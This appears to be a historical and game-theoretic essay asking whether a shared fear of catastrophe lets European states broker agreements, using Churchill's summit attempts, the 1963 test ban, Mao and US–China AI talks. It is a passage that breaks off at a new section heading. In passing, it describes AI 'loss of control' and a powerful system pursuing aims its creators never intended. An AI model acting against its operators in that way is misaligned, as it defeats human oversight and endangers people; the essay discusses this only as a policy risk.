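# Shared fear of catastrophe as a condition for European brokering: nuclear war and advanced AI

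## The claim that brokering needs a shared fear, and how to test it

During the Cold War, several European governments tried to broker agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. A broker is a third party that helps two rivals reach an agreement by carrying messages, proposing terms, hosting talks or applying pressure. It need not be neutral. Britain, which spent years pressing for the nuclear test ban that the superpowers signed in 1963, was an American ally throughout. A common explanation of these efforts is that the superpowers had reason to listen because both feared a nuclear war that either could start, and Europeans had reason to keep trying because they expected to be the battlefield.

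The explanation matters again because of artificial intelligence. The United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In September 2026 they agreed to hold talks on AI, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. If European brokering worked in the Cold War because the rivals shared a fear, a European government that hopes to repeat it should first find out whether the United States and China share one too. If it worked for other reasons, the government should examine those instead.

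"Shared fear" needs a strict definition, or almost any two rivals would count as having one. Two rivals share a fear when both fear the same outcome and each thinks its own conduct could cause it. Two governments that each fear defeat by the other do not share a fear in this sense, because each hopes for the outcome the other fears. A shared fear is *known* when each rival believes that the other also fears the outcome.

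### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

People who link brokering to shared fear may mean any of three things. They may mean that shared fear is necessary, so that brokering fails without it however skilled the broker is. They may mean that it is sufficient, so that rivals who fear the same thing will come to terms with little help from a broker. Or they may mean only that it helps brokering succeed.

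Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), comes closest to claiming that a shared fear is sufficient. In GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), Greminger writes that seeing the same threat "may be sufficient" to get rival powers to the table, and that Washington and Beijing may yet prove it. The supporting examples are the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation, all problems on which states with very different world views have cooperated. Because the list includes only cases of cooperation, it cannot show how often a common threat failed to produce any. The claim is also only about getting rivals to the table, which is far short of reaching an agreement.

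The claim that brokering needs a shared fear tends to be presented as history rather than stated as a rule. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) describes how the superpowers reached the point at which neither could attack without provoking a reply that would destroy it, and how each then learned to limit itself. Some restraint came earlier in the paper's own chronology, although a quick reading suggests that it all followed mutual vulnerability. While each superpower was still seeking superiority, the two had already agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and had banned atmospheric nuclear tests to protect their citizens from fallout.

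A defender of the necessary version can fairly reply that two sides can both fear nuclear war without having equal arsenals. According to Kissinger and Allison, American intelligence estimated in 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful American first strike, which was reason enough for fear. But fear of fallout from tests is different from fear of nuclear war, and if every common worry counts as "the shared fear," the claim will be confirmed every time.

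Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, makes the modest version of the claim in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He lists dangers that give both countries reason to talk: terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons, military systems that set off a conflict by accident, and, further ahead, a powerful AI system pursuing aims its creators never intended. Talking was still difficult. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, a sentence that took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan blames Chinese suspicion of American risk-reduction proposals, and the awkwardness for Beijing of breaking with Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. Sullivan worked for one of the two sides and has some reason to overstate the difficulty. Even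 allowing for that, the case is evidence against the view that a common danger is enough.

### Stalemates, aversions and security regimes

The political scientist I. William Zartman has the best-known theory of when rivals become willing to negotiate. Zartman calls a conflict "ripe" when both sides see themselves in a painful deadlock that they cannot escape by escalating, and sense that a negotiated way out is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) describes this condition as necessary but not sufficient for negotiations to begin.

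In ripeness theory, a looming or narrowly avoided catastrophe helps because it sets a deadline or teaches a lesson, but Zartman is explicit that a hurting stalemate can exist without one. The pain need not be equal on the two sides or have the same cause. In El Salvador in 1989, the rebels launched their largest offensive of the war and reached the capital. They learned that they could not spark a popular uprising, while the country's elites learned that the army could not defend them. The UN mediator Alvaro de Soto dated the chance of serious talks from that moment. South Africa between 1990 and 1994 looks more like a case of shared fear, since both sides negotiated because of a catastrophe they saw coming rather than casualties they were already suffering. Ripeness theory therefore allows that shared fear can lead to negotiation, but it does not support the claim that nothing else can.

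Trying to frighten rivals into agreement can backfire, because more pain sometimes produces more resistance. In Zartman's account of the hostage crisis of 1979–1981, Washington assumed that pressure would persuade Iran to agree, while Iran's leaders thought the pressure itself justified holding out. Even when pain starts talks, it is not enough to conclude them. Zartman (2007), in *Negotiation and Conflict Management*, adds that the parties must turn their vague sense of a way out into a formula attractive enough for both to accept.

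Arthur Stein, another political scientist, used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Coordination and collaboration* (Stein, 1982) separates two situations in which self-interested states gain by deciding jointly. In a dilemma of common interests, each state's best individual move leads to a result that all of them like less than another they could have had. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. In a dilemma of common aversions, states disagree about which result is best but agree on at least one they all want to avoid. Two drivers meeting on a road do not much mind whether the rule is to keep left or right, as long as they do not collide.

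How much enforcement an agreement needs depends on whether it solves a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma. A rule of the road enforces itself because drivers who break it immediately hurt themselves. An agreement that solves a prisoner's dilemma needs monitoring and some way to secure compliance, because each side can still gain by cheating after it signs. To describe two drivers heading toward each other, we therefore need to know what each gains by swerving last, as well as that both fear a collision.

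Stein also describes an easier situation, the assurance game, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but will restrain itself only if it expects the other to do the same. Information about the other side's preferences can be enough to secure that restraint. Stein gives the example of extradition treaties. States are willing to hand over fugitives, and some want a treaty only to be sure that others will reciprocate.

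Robert Jervis studied the same difficulty in military security. Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that measures making one state safer often make its neighbours less safe, and that without a world government, states struggle to achieve shared goals. Cooperation becomes more likely when mutual hostility does great harm, when being exploited does little, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. In 1982 Jervis asked when great powers can build a *security regime*, a set of rules and norms under which they hold back because they expect others to do the same. His model was the Concert of Europe after the Napoleonic Wars. For a regime to form, each power must believe that the others value mutual security as it does, and a single power that sees expansion as the surest way to be safe can prevent it. Jervis did not think that American–Soviet relations at the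 time amounted to a security regime.

Jervis argued, against the usual shared-fear claim, that a wish on both sides to avoid all-out nuclear war is not enough to make them cooperate, because one side alone can avoid it by giving way. A common fear can therefore invite exploitation as easily as cooperation.

### A worked example

A simple numerical example makes these arguments easier to compare. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each side then subtracts an expected loss, *d*, for the disaster it fears. It does so whenever either side races, because the disaster would reach it no matter who caused it. The table lists A's payoff first.

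| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1 − d, 4 − d |
| **A races** | 4 − d, 1 − d | 2 − d, 2 − d |

When *d* = 0, nobody is afraid and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing whether B restrains (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

With *d* = 2 on both sides, this becomes an assurance game. If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If B races, A gets −1 by restraining and 0 by racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing its choice alone. A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B restraining. A's expected payoff is 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 from restraint and 2*p* from racing, so restraint is at least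 as good when *p* is one half or more.

The same algebra shows that, for any loss *d*, a side restrains only if *p* ≥ 1/*d*. If the loss is below 1, the side never restrains, however much it trusts its rival. If the loss is 4, *p* must be at least one quarter, and if the loss is 10, at least one tenth. Greater fear reduces the trust needed for restraint, but never to zero, because a side certain that its rival will race does better by racing too.

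Suppose next that only A is afraid, with *d* = 2 for A and 0 for B. B races whatever A does, just as in the first case. A can see this, so it races too, despite its fear. The outcome is 0 for A and 2 for B.

The result depends on the assumption that both sides suffer the loss if even one of them races. If disaster instead strikes only when both race, and *d* is still 2, a side facing a racer now prefers to give way (1 against 0), but a side facing restraint prefers to race (4 against 3). Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. It captures the problem Jervis described, in which both sides fear the crash and each hopes the other fears it more. In Stein's analysis, the players can still settle on mutual restraint in chicken, but each then needs assurances that the other will not defect. Zartman describes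 ripeness as a shift in the parties' eyes from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken, which would mean that even at the ripe moment each party would gain by defecting if it expected the other to cooperate.

### What a broker can change, and what it cannot

In the earlier case where both sides are afraid and *d* = 2, suppose each side thinks there is only a 40 per cent chance that the other is afraid, and knows that an unafraid rival would race. Restraint is then worth at most 0.6 and racing 0.8, so both race and each ends with 0. Both governments would have preferred mutual restraint, but they race because neither knows enough about the other.

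A broker can achieve the most with the least effort here. If it persuades each side that the other's fear is real, and raises the estimate from 40 to 70 per cent, restraint becomes the better choice (1.8 against 1.4). The broker has to persuade both sides, because A restrains only if it expects B to restrain, and B restrains only if it believes A is afraid. A therefore also needs some confidence that the message has reached B.

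The difficulty is getting the rivals to believe the broker. A broker that wants calm above everything has a reason to report fear on both sides even if it found none. If A thinks the broker would give the same report in every case, the report carries no information and A's estimate stays at 40 per cent. If A thinks the broker always reports real fear but would invent it a quarter of the time when there was none, the estimate rises to about 73 per cent (0.4 divided by 0.55). A reaches the break-even point if it expects the broker to invent fear two times in three when there is none. Kydd (2003) used a formal bargaining model to work out when a mediator is credible, and concluded that the incentive to shade the truth is strong enough to make bias useful, because a side has more reason to believe unwelcome news from a mediator that favours it.

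That contradicts the common picture of the honest neutral, but practical experience supports it. *International Mediation* (Zartman and Touval, 1985) drew on eight cases and found that rivals accept a mediator because they think it can produce an acceptable result, not because it is impartial. Pakistan accepted Soviet mediation in 1966 although Moscow was close to India, partly because that closeness meant Moscow could win India's agreement. The United States accepted Algeria as a mediator in the hostage crisis because Algerians could reach people around Ayatollah Khomeini. *Bias, Prenegotiation and Leverage in Mediation* (Zartman, 2008) specifies that the other party has to expect the biased mediator to secure the agreement of the side it favours. An ally that cannot influence its own patron does not meet this condition.

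Zartman and Touval divide what mediators do into three roles. The *communicator* carries messages between parties who cannot or dare not speak directly. The *formulator* invents terms that the parties are too committed to think of for themselves. The *manipulator* uses its own power to reward and threaten to push them towards agreement. In the example above, the communicator changes *p*, the estimate of the other side's restraint, the formulator changes the options on offer, and only the manipulator changes the payoffs.

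If only A is afraid, no message from a broker can bring about mutual restraint. B would have to change its view of the danger, and if B has looked at the evidence and remains unworried, a truthful broker can only tell A so. That might even end restraint that A was keeping up by mistake. But if a manipulator offers B a reward worth more than 1 for restraint, B does better by restraining whatever A does, and A, now sure of B, restrains too. A rich or powerful enough broker can therefore make up for B's lack of fear, and so can a trade that gives B something else it wants. The claim that shared fear is necessary is thus false in the model. Whether it is false in practice depends on whether any European government ever had that much to offer a superpower.

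Exposure, the harm the broker itself would suffer if the rivals failed to agree, gives it a motive to mediate but can also weaken its position. Wanting to shield one's own interests from other people's quarrels is one of the two reasons for mediating that Zartman and Touval identify, along with wanting influence. But they also find that mediators usually fear failure more than the parties do, and that this weakens the mediators' leverage, since the parties can wait. If exposure makes a broker desperate for calm, it also gives the rivals a reason to discount the broker's reports. The most useful source of leverage in the eight cases was the parties' own sense that they needed a way out, which a mediator can strengthen but cannot create from nothing.

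### Applying the example to AI

Two kinds of danger from AI come up repeatedly in the debate over US–China talks. *Loss of control* means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. *Misuse* means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example by launching cyberattacks or building weapons.

A severe loss of control would resemble the first version of the game, since a system that escaped its American or Chinese developers could harm both countries. One side's restraint would not protect it. Misuse by terrorists is similar if the model they use could have come from either country. Misuse by the rival government differs because one side's loss may be the other's gain, and that kind of fear is a reason to race.

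With AI, the value of *d* is disputed. Governments basically knew what they were dealing with in nuclear weapons, as Sullivan puts it, but informed people disagree about how far and how fast AI will go. The gain from racing alone is also disputed. If a government thinks it is worth 6 rather than 4, an expected loss of 2 no longer deters it, because 6 − 2 is still more than 3, so a government can sincerely fear advanced AI and race anyway. Verification is a further problem because algorithms are much harder to count than missiles. A broker that reports honestly on what a government fears may be unable to report on what that government's laboratories do.

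### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to each Cold War case, to the agreements that rivals reached without a common fear, and to AI.

1. Did both rivals fear the same outcome, and did each think its own conduct could bring it about?
2. Did each know that the other feared it?
3. How exposed was the broker?
4. What did the broker change?

Evidence of shared fear has to date from before the agreement, and should preferably come from what leaders told their own colleagues. Public speeches are weak evidence, since a government may talk up a danger to embarrass a rival or play it down to look strong. Critics have accused ripeness theory of circularity, of calling a conflict ripe because talks succeeded. Zartman answers that one can look for signs of ripeness independently of the result, and a test of shared fear has to do the same.

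The second question distinguishes the assurance game with good information from the one in which both sides race by mistake. The third matters for the reasons just given, and answering it requires looking at how exposure affected the broker's bargaining position as well as its motives. The fourth is the hardest, because it requires judging what the rivals would have done without the broker. The broker may have opened a channel, supplied a clause or changed a payoff, or the superpowers may have settled matters without its help. It also matters whether the rivals opened talks, signed an agreement or kept one, because a fear strong enough to start talks may not be strong enough to produce an agreement.

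The necessary version is false if brokering has clearly succeeded even once without a shared fear, and the sufficient version is false if rivals have clearly failed to agree even once despite a known shared fear and a willing broker. The helpful version is harder to refute because a single failure doesn't contradict it. Testing it requires comparing cases. If it is true, brokers should get further, or make progress sooner, where rivals knew they shared a fear than where they did not. A handful of cases can make that more or less plausible but cannot settle it, particularly because failed brokers tend to leave thinner records than successful ones.

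## Britain between the superpowers, 1953–1963: a failed summit plan and a test ban

Britain tried twice in ten years to broker an agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1953 and 1954 the prime minister, Winston Churchill, sought a summit with Stalin's successors but did not get one. From 1959 Harold Macmillan, also a Conservative prime minister, worked for a ban on nuclear tests, and in August 1963 Britain signed one with both superpowers. A nuclear war would have devastated Britain throughout this period, so that danger cannot explain why one attempt failed and the other partly succeeded. Churchill's failed attempt is unusually well documented because it nearly broke up the Cabinet.

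### What a nuclear war would have done to Britain and West Germany

In the winter of 1954–55 the civil servant William Strath and a group of experts worked out what would happen if the Soviet Union dropped ten 10-megaton hydrogen bombs on Britain. *A Threat of the Utmost Gravity to our Survival as a Nation* (Hall 2026) summarises their report. If the attack came without warning, 12 million people would die and another 4 million would be seriously injured, together nearly a third of the population. Fallout from a single bomb would spread 100 to 200 miles, so almost nowhere in the country would be free of risk. Strath thought it very doubtful that Britain could go on fighting.

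The ten bombs would have had 45 times the force of everything the Allies dropped on Germany, Italy and occupied France in the Second World War, according to passages quoted in The Irish Times' *Archive reveals fears of nuclear carnage*. In *Fall-out from a hydrogen bomb*, the Cabinet Secretary, Brook (1955), reported that the Home Defence Committee and the heads of the departments concerned endorsed the conclusions of this analysis in substance.

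In a war, West Germans would also face their own allies' bombs. In June 1955 NATO air forces rehearsed a nuclear war in Europe in an exercise called Carte Blanche, simulating the dropping of more than 300 bombs, most of them on German soil. According to The National Interest's *A War Game Was NATO's First Glimpse*, the estimated toll in Germany was 1.7 million dead and 3.5 million wounded, and the result horrified the West German public. West Germany's air force took no part; it did not officially exist until half a year later, according to the Bundeswehr's *History of defence planning*.

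These figures date from 1955, too late to have influenced Churchill in 1953. But British leaders had a fair idea of the danger before Strath put numbers on it. In June 1954 the American ambassador in London reported that awareness of what a hydrogen bomb would do to Britain was strengthening the wish to avoid anything that might lead to war (Aldrich, 1954, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Aldrich) to the Department of State*).

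Some British ministers feared the United States as much as the Soviet Union. According to the Cabinet Secretary's notes at the National Archives (1954), Lord Salisbury, a senior minister, told colleagues in July 1954 that the main danger came from the United States, which might decide to force the issue while the Soviet Union was still vulnerable. Few Soviet bombers could yet reach American cities, but London was well within their range. So when Churchill tried to broker a summit, Britain was in more danger than the United States.

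### Churchill's summit, 1953

Soon after Stalin died in March 1953, Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower to ask whether they should approach the new Soviet leaders separately or together (*Prime Minister Churchill to President Eisenhower*). On 4 May he sent Eisenhower a draft message to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, suggesting that Churchill visit Moscow (Churchill Archives Centre, 1953). Eisenhower advised against it.

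In *Prime Minister Churchill to President Eisenhower* (1953), Churchill replied that he was not afraid of a "solitary pilgrimage", which could at worst harm his own reputation. He expected self-interest to guide Soviet policy and wanted to meet the new leaders, of whom only Molotov had any contacts abroad. In *President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Churchill*, Eisenhower answered that he objected only to the effect of such a visit on friends and on "others not so friendly". He saw no alternative to building up Western strength. Neither letter mentions nuclear weapons.

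Churchill then made the idea public in a speech to the House of Commons (Hansard, *HC Deb 11 May 1953 vol 515 cc883-1004*). He called for a conference "on the highest level", with as few people as possible and no rigid agenda. He recommended settling individual disputes, such as those over Korea and Austria, without waiting for a general settlement. He hoped the leaders might at least come away feeling they could do better than tear the human race to bits.

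Churchill drew on the Locarno Treaty of 1925, in which Britain had promised to help France if Germany attacked and Germany if France attacked. He suggested that the same idea might work between Germany and Russia, which he said had a right to be sure that nobody would repeat Hitler's invasion. In the same speech he promised that Britain would not sacrifice West Germany, and he hoped for early approval of the European Defence Community (EDC), a planned West European army that would include West German troops. It's hard to see how he could have delivered all of this, because for Moscow a guarantee against German attack was a poor substitute for a Germany without an army.

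Washington was unenthusiastic about Churchill's wish for a meeting "without long delay". *U.S. SUPPORT UNLIKELY*, a contemporary press report in Papers Past, contrasted his wish with the established State Department view that such meetings had little value without long preparation and successful lower-level talks. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles held to that view. When a reporter asked Eisenhower whether he too wanted a conference that included Russia, he answered "Not in those terms" (transcript, The American Presidency Project).

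Churchill sent Molotov a secret message presenting a planned meeting of the three Western leaders in Bermuda as a chance to build bridges between East and West. He then had a severe stroke in June 1953, and the meeting slipped to December. In the published diary of Malik, the Soviet ambassador in London, the editors conclude that all of the British leadership's attempts that year to persuade Moscow to hold top-level talks failed (Malik, 1953).

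One reason was that Moscow doubted whether Churchill could deliver anything. In August Christopher Soames, Churchill's son-in-law and parliamentary aide, told the ambassador he knew that Soviet representatives thought Churchill could do nothing without Eisenhower. Soames called this mistaken, but in the same conversation, as Malik (1953) recorded it, he largely confirmed the Soviet view by saying that Churchill was doing everything to make Eisenhower agree to a four-power meeting. Churchill clearly did not meet Zartman's condition for a useful biased mediator, which is the ability to secure its own side's agreement.

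Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier, did not directly mention Churchill's proposal in a major speech that same month. The British ambassador in Moscow, Gascoigne (1953), noted in a telegram Malenkov's complaint that "certain political circles in Britain" recognised only in words that countries could settle their disputes. Gascoigne took some comfort from Malenkov's denial that a third world war was inevitable.

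### Whether Moscow was afraid

On 12 March 1954 Malenkov went further and said that a new world war would mean the destruction of world civilisation. Time's *THE COLD WAR* explained that this was news to Russians because their leaders had told them for years that such a war would destroy only capitalism. Malenkov was not speaking for the whole leadership, which weakens the speech as evidence of a shared fear. By the end of April he had gone back to the old formula, and in January 1955 the Central Committee of the Communist Party used the speech as one of its grounds for removing him as premier.

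The Committee's decree, included in the Wilson Center's *Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955), condemned Malenkov's remark as "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". The stated reason was that such talk made people passive and so helped enemies who relied on "atomic blackmail". Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told the same meeting that a war would bring down capitalism and expand Soviet borders.

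These men may really have believed that they would win a nuclear war, but the decree's reasoning works just as well for a government that is afraid and thinks it dangerous to admit it. Khrushchev hinted at this at the Central Committee meeting that condemned Malenkov. According to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955), he said he had worried in the spring of 1953 that if Churchill came to Moscow and met Malenkov alone, Malenkov would "get frightened and surrender". Khrushchev was attacking a rival and remembering events almost two years old, so the remark is weak evidence about 1953. It is better evidence that in 1955 he saw fear as something an opponent could use, a danger Jervis also warned of.

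In August 1954, Aldrich reported in another telegram of the same title that Churchill did not believe the Russians appreciated what a war would do to them (Aldrich, 1954). So part of Churchill's plan as broker was to create a fear that both sides knew they shared, rather than rely on an existing one.

### The second try, July 1954

Churchill raised the summit again at the White House on 25 June 1954. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Meeting of President Eisenhower and Prime Minister Churchill* (1954) describes his offer to go first himself, on a "reconnaissance in force". Eisenhower did not refuse, but he wanted no Chinese Communists at any such talks. He suggested that the vice-president and Dulles might begin them, and that he could join for a few days if they went well. When the conversation turned to Germany, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, warned that unless West Germany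 regained its sovereignty by October, Moscow would be able to pull the Germans over to its side.

On the ship home Churchill wrote to Molotov to propose a meeting of Britain and the Soviet Union alone. Molotov's answer was sympathetic, according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1954). Churchill had not consulted the Cabinet, and the notes at the National Archives give a good idea of what followed:

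- Salisbury said he would resign if the Cabinet agreed to a meeting without the Americans.
- Eden expected nothing of value from it, since the Soviet position on Europe had not moved, but would let Churchill try if the meeting was not on Soviet soil.
- Macmillan, then housing minister, thought that if Moscow accepted, it would be because it saw a chance to drive Britain and America further apart.
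- Churchill said that he too might resign. Aldrich heard that he had even threatened to form a coalition with the Labour opposition.

Salisbury, the minister who feared that the United States would cause a war, concluded that Britain had to keep the West united above all, and that Washington would hardly respect that unity if Britain approached Moscow without consulting it. Churchill drew the opposite conclusion from much the same danger. Britain's exposure to nuclear war gave both men a strong motive to prevent one, but it did not determine whether they favoured brokering.

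A Soviet note of 24 July gave the Cabinet a way out of its difficulty over Churchill's proposal. The note proposed a conference of 32 countries on European security, which ministers took to be an attempt to stop the EDC. Two days later they agreed to tell Molotov that Churchill's proposal was on hold. Eden argued that the West would lose the Germans if it did not anchor Germany to itself.

The events of 1954 and 1955 are the best evidence that Germany was the main obstacle to a summit. The French parliament rejected the EDC in August 1954, the allies found another way to rearm West Germany, and it joined NATO in May 1955. In the same month the Soviet Union signed the Austrian treaty that Churchill had wanted as a first gesture. In July, three months after Churchill retired, the American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva. Once the West had settled the German question in its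 own favour, talks were less risky for it and Moscow had less reason to hold out.

This is an imperfect test, because between July 1954 and July 1955 Malenkov fell from power and everyone had another year to think about hydrogen bombs. But there is no sign that either side's fear rose sharply in that time, and the Geneva meeting produced no agreement on Germany or disarmament. A stronger shared fear might have brought the leaders together sooner, but it would not have given them a solution for Germany.

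### Macmillan and the number of inspections

By 1959 Britain was in a better position to broker. It had tested hydrogen bombs, and a 1958 agreement gave it access to American weapons information, so it could accept an end to testing. As one of the three nuclear powers, it also had a seat at the test-ban conference that opened in Geneva in October 1958, so Macmillan, unlike Churchill, did not have to spend two years asking for a meeting.

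The conference was stuck on verification. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but the tremor from a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying.

Macmillan went to Moscow in February 1959, during a crisis over Berlin. He suggested to Khrushchev that the two sides stop arguing about which tremors justified an inspection and agree on a fixed number of inspections each year. In April Eisenhower offered a narrower treaty banning only atmospheric tests, which would require no inspectors. Khrushchev rejected it and took up Macmillan's quota proposal instead.

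This was the kind of contribution Zartman and Touval expect from a formulator. It replaced a dispute about principle with a dispute about a number, which is usually easier to settle, though not in this case. In 1960 the Americans wanted about twenty inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy offering two or three, believing that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said this would be enough. Dean denied it. The Americans came down to seven but no further, because Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty. Macmillan thought the remaining gap far too small to justify failure and pressed Kennedy to narrow it, but the two sides never closed it.

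Macmillan had more success in getting Washington to keep pursuing a test ban. In March 1960 he flew to the United States and helped persuade Eisenhower to accept a temporary halt to the small underground tests that a treaty could not yet cover. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit, where Macmillan had hoped to complete the deal, collapsed.

In September 1961 the Soviet Union ended an informal pause in nuclear testing that had lasted almost three years. Kennedy then wanted to use Christmas Island, a British possession in the Pacific, for American tests. Macmillan agreed, and asked for another diplomatic effort in return. Control of the island gave him modest leverage of a kind Churchill had lacked.

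On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted two draft treaties in Geneva. One banned all tests and required inspections, while the other banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspections. The Soviet Union rejected both within days, but less than a year later it agreed to a treaty very close to the second.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and imposed a naval blockade. By then the American homeland was vulnerable to attack, as the casualty estimate cited by Kissinger and Allison shows. For nearly two weeks both governments faced the possibility of a war that neither had planned.

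The crisis is better evidence of shared fear than anything from 1954, because the two leaders wrote to each other about it privately during the crisis. On 26 October Khrushchev compared them to two men pulling on a rope with the knot of war tied in it. The harder they pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until neither could untie it. This fits the definition of a shared fear almost exactly. Khrushchev was bargaining, so his words alone are weak evidence, but two days later he agreed to withdraw the missiles, although this considerably damaged his prestige. Kennedy replied on 28 October that they should now give priority to the questions of nuclear proliferation and a test ban.

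Britain did not broker the end of the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy telephoned Macmillan often, mostly to tell him what was happening. Macmillan offered to immobilise the 60 American Thor missiles based in Britain if that would help Khrushchev to back down, but Kennedy did not take up the offer. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, made the decisive bargain in secret with the Soviet ambassador in Washington, promising that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Britain was as exposed to nuclear war as before, but once both superpowers were frightened and knew it, they dealt with each other directly.

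### From the crisis to the treaty

The argument over inspections went on for months after the Cuban missile crisis, which suggests that the crisis alone was not enough to produce a treaty. In March 1963 Macmillan sent Kennedy a long letter urging a new attempt, and in April the two wrote jointly to Khrushchev. His answer was discouraging, but they then offered to send senior envoys to Moscow, and he accepted in early June. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June, in a speech that also promised not to resume atmospheric tests if others held back. On 2 July Khrushchev said that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests.

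That removed the need for inspectors, and the talks in Moscow took only ten days. Averell Harriman for the United States and Andrei Gromyko for the Soviet Union settled most of the remaining issues, including a withdrawal clause. Lord Hailsham, the British envoy, had little influence. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963.

Moscow rejected a partial test ban two months before the Cuban missile crisis and accepted one nine months after it, which favours the crisis as an explanation. But other things also happened in those months, and each rival explanation accounts for part of the result.

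A partial ban was worth having because it would reduce fallout. The tests of 1961 and 1962 released more fallout than those of any earlier two years, and protest movements in Britain and America had made it a political issue. However, those movements were already strong in the late 1950s, and the Soviet government faced nothing like them at home, so they do not explain why Khrushchev changed his mind in the summer of 1963.

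Better detection has a similar weakness as an explanation. New seismic research helped the Americans reduce the number of inspections they asked for, but the treaty the three governments signed did not depend on that research. The governments could already have monitored an atmospheric ban in 1959, when Eisenhower first offered one.

German and Chinese nuclear ambitions are harder to dismiss. Moscow wanted West Germany to sign a treaty that would make it harder for the country to develop a bomb, although West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own territory. Kennedy told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest, and China rejected the treaty. Still, talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties broke down in Moscow that July while Harriman was there. The Soviet government had given up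 on Chinese goodwill, so it had one less reason to refuse a deal with the West.

The Chinese explanation is also hard to separate from the Cuban one, because the quarrel with China grew worse when Beijing publicly ridiculed Khrushchev for backing down over Cuba. The most plausible account is that Cuba made both leaders want an agreement, the break with China made it easier for Khrushchev to sign one, and dropping underground tests made it possible by avoiding the inspection problem, which fear had not solved.

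Britain got further in 1963, when the fear was known, than in 1954, when it was not, as the helpful version of the claim predicts. But the comparison is limited evidence, because Macmillan also had a place in the negotiations, an island that the Americans wanted and a much narrower aim than Churchill's, and he faced no dispute as large as German rearmament.

Macmillan may have made a real difference by bringing the talks forward a few months, but nobody can show that he did. He proposed the quota, but it ended in deadlock and formed no part of the final treaty. His strongest claim to influence comes from the spring of 1963, when he kept pressing Kennedy after the talks had stalled and the two of them proposed the mission to Moscow. Kennedy wanted a test ban anyway and might have sent someone without him, though perhaps later. A delay could have mattered, because by the autumn Kennedy would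 have been closer to an election, and Khrushchev had only a little more than a year left in power.

Washington and Moscow needed no broker for the other agreement of that summer. During the Cuban missile crisis, urgent messages had taken hours to send, translate and deliver. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link between their capitals, the "hotline", so that they could communicate quickly and directly in the next emergency. Britain was not a party, although the cable ran through London.

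## China's refusal of the test ban, 1957–1964

Five days before Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the test-ban treaty, the Chinese government denounced it as a "dirty fraud". China had no nuclear weapons then and tested its first bomb fourteen months later. Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Chinese Communist Party, had a reputation as the one major leader who did not fear nuclear war. If that reputation was accurate, China rejected restraint because it lacked the fear that had brought the superpowers together. If Mao did fear nuclear war and refused the treaty anyway, shared fear explains less about agreements than the Cuban case suggests.

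### Mao in Moscow, November 1957

Mao's reputation on nuclear war rests largely on a speech he gave to a gathering of 68 communist parties in Moscow on 18 November 1957. A Soviet record of the interpreter's words survives as *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech* (Mao, 1957). Mao guessed that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, then said that this was probably too low. He called the prospect "very scary". But he said that even if half of mankind died, it would not be so bad, because the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the population would recover within a century.

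According to Peace and Health Blog's *China, Russia, and the Bomb* (2022), Khrushchev remembered Mao's speech as a promise of victory in any war, conventional or nuclear, and recalled that it startled the audience. The stenographer noted laughter twice, when Mao joked about the rout of the French in Vietnam and about the Americans' failure to launch even a potato, but no reaction to the passage on nuclear war. In the memoirs he dictated after his fall, Khrushchev also recalled that Antonín Novotný, the Czechoslovak leader, objected that his country had only 12 million people and would lose every one of them. Khrushchev had quarrelled bitterly with Mao by the time he told these stories, so he had reason to make the speech sound worse than it was. Still, Novotný's objection is easy to believe, because an estimate that half of mankind would survive offered no comfort to a small country between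 the two blocs.

The rest of the speech is less alarming. Mao said the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace and should use all means to get them, because by then China might overtake Britain in steel production. He presented the death toll as a worst case if the other side forced a war on them, and said the Chinese leadership had met several times to discuss the danger. During the same visit he signed a manifesto calling for an immediate end to nuclear tests, and the Soviet government later reminded him of this in *A Reply to Peking* (1963).

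### The paper tiger

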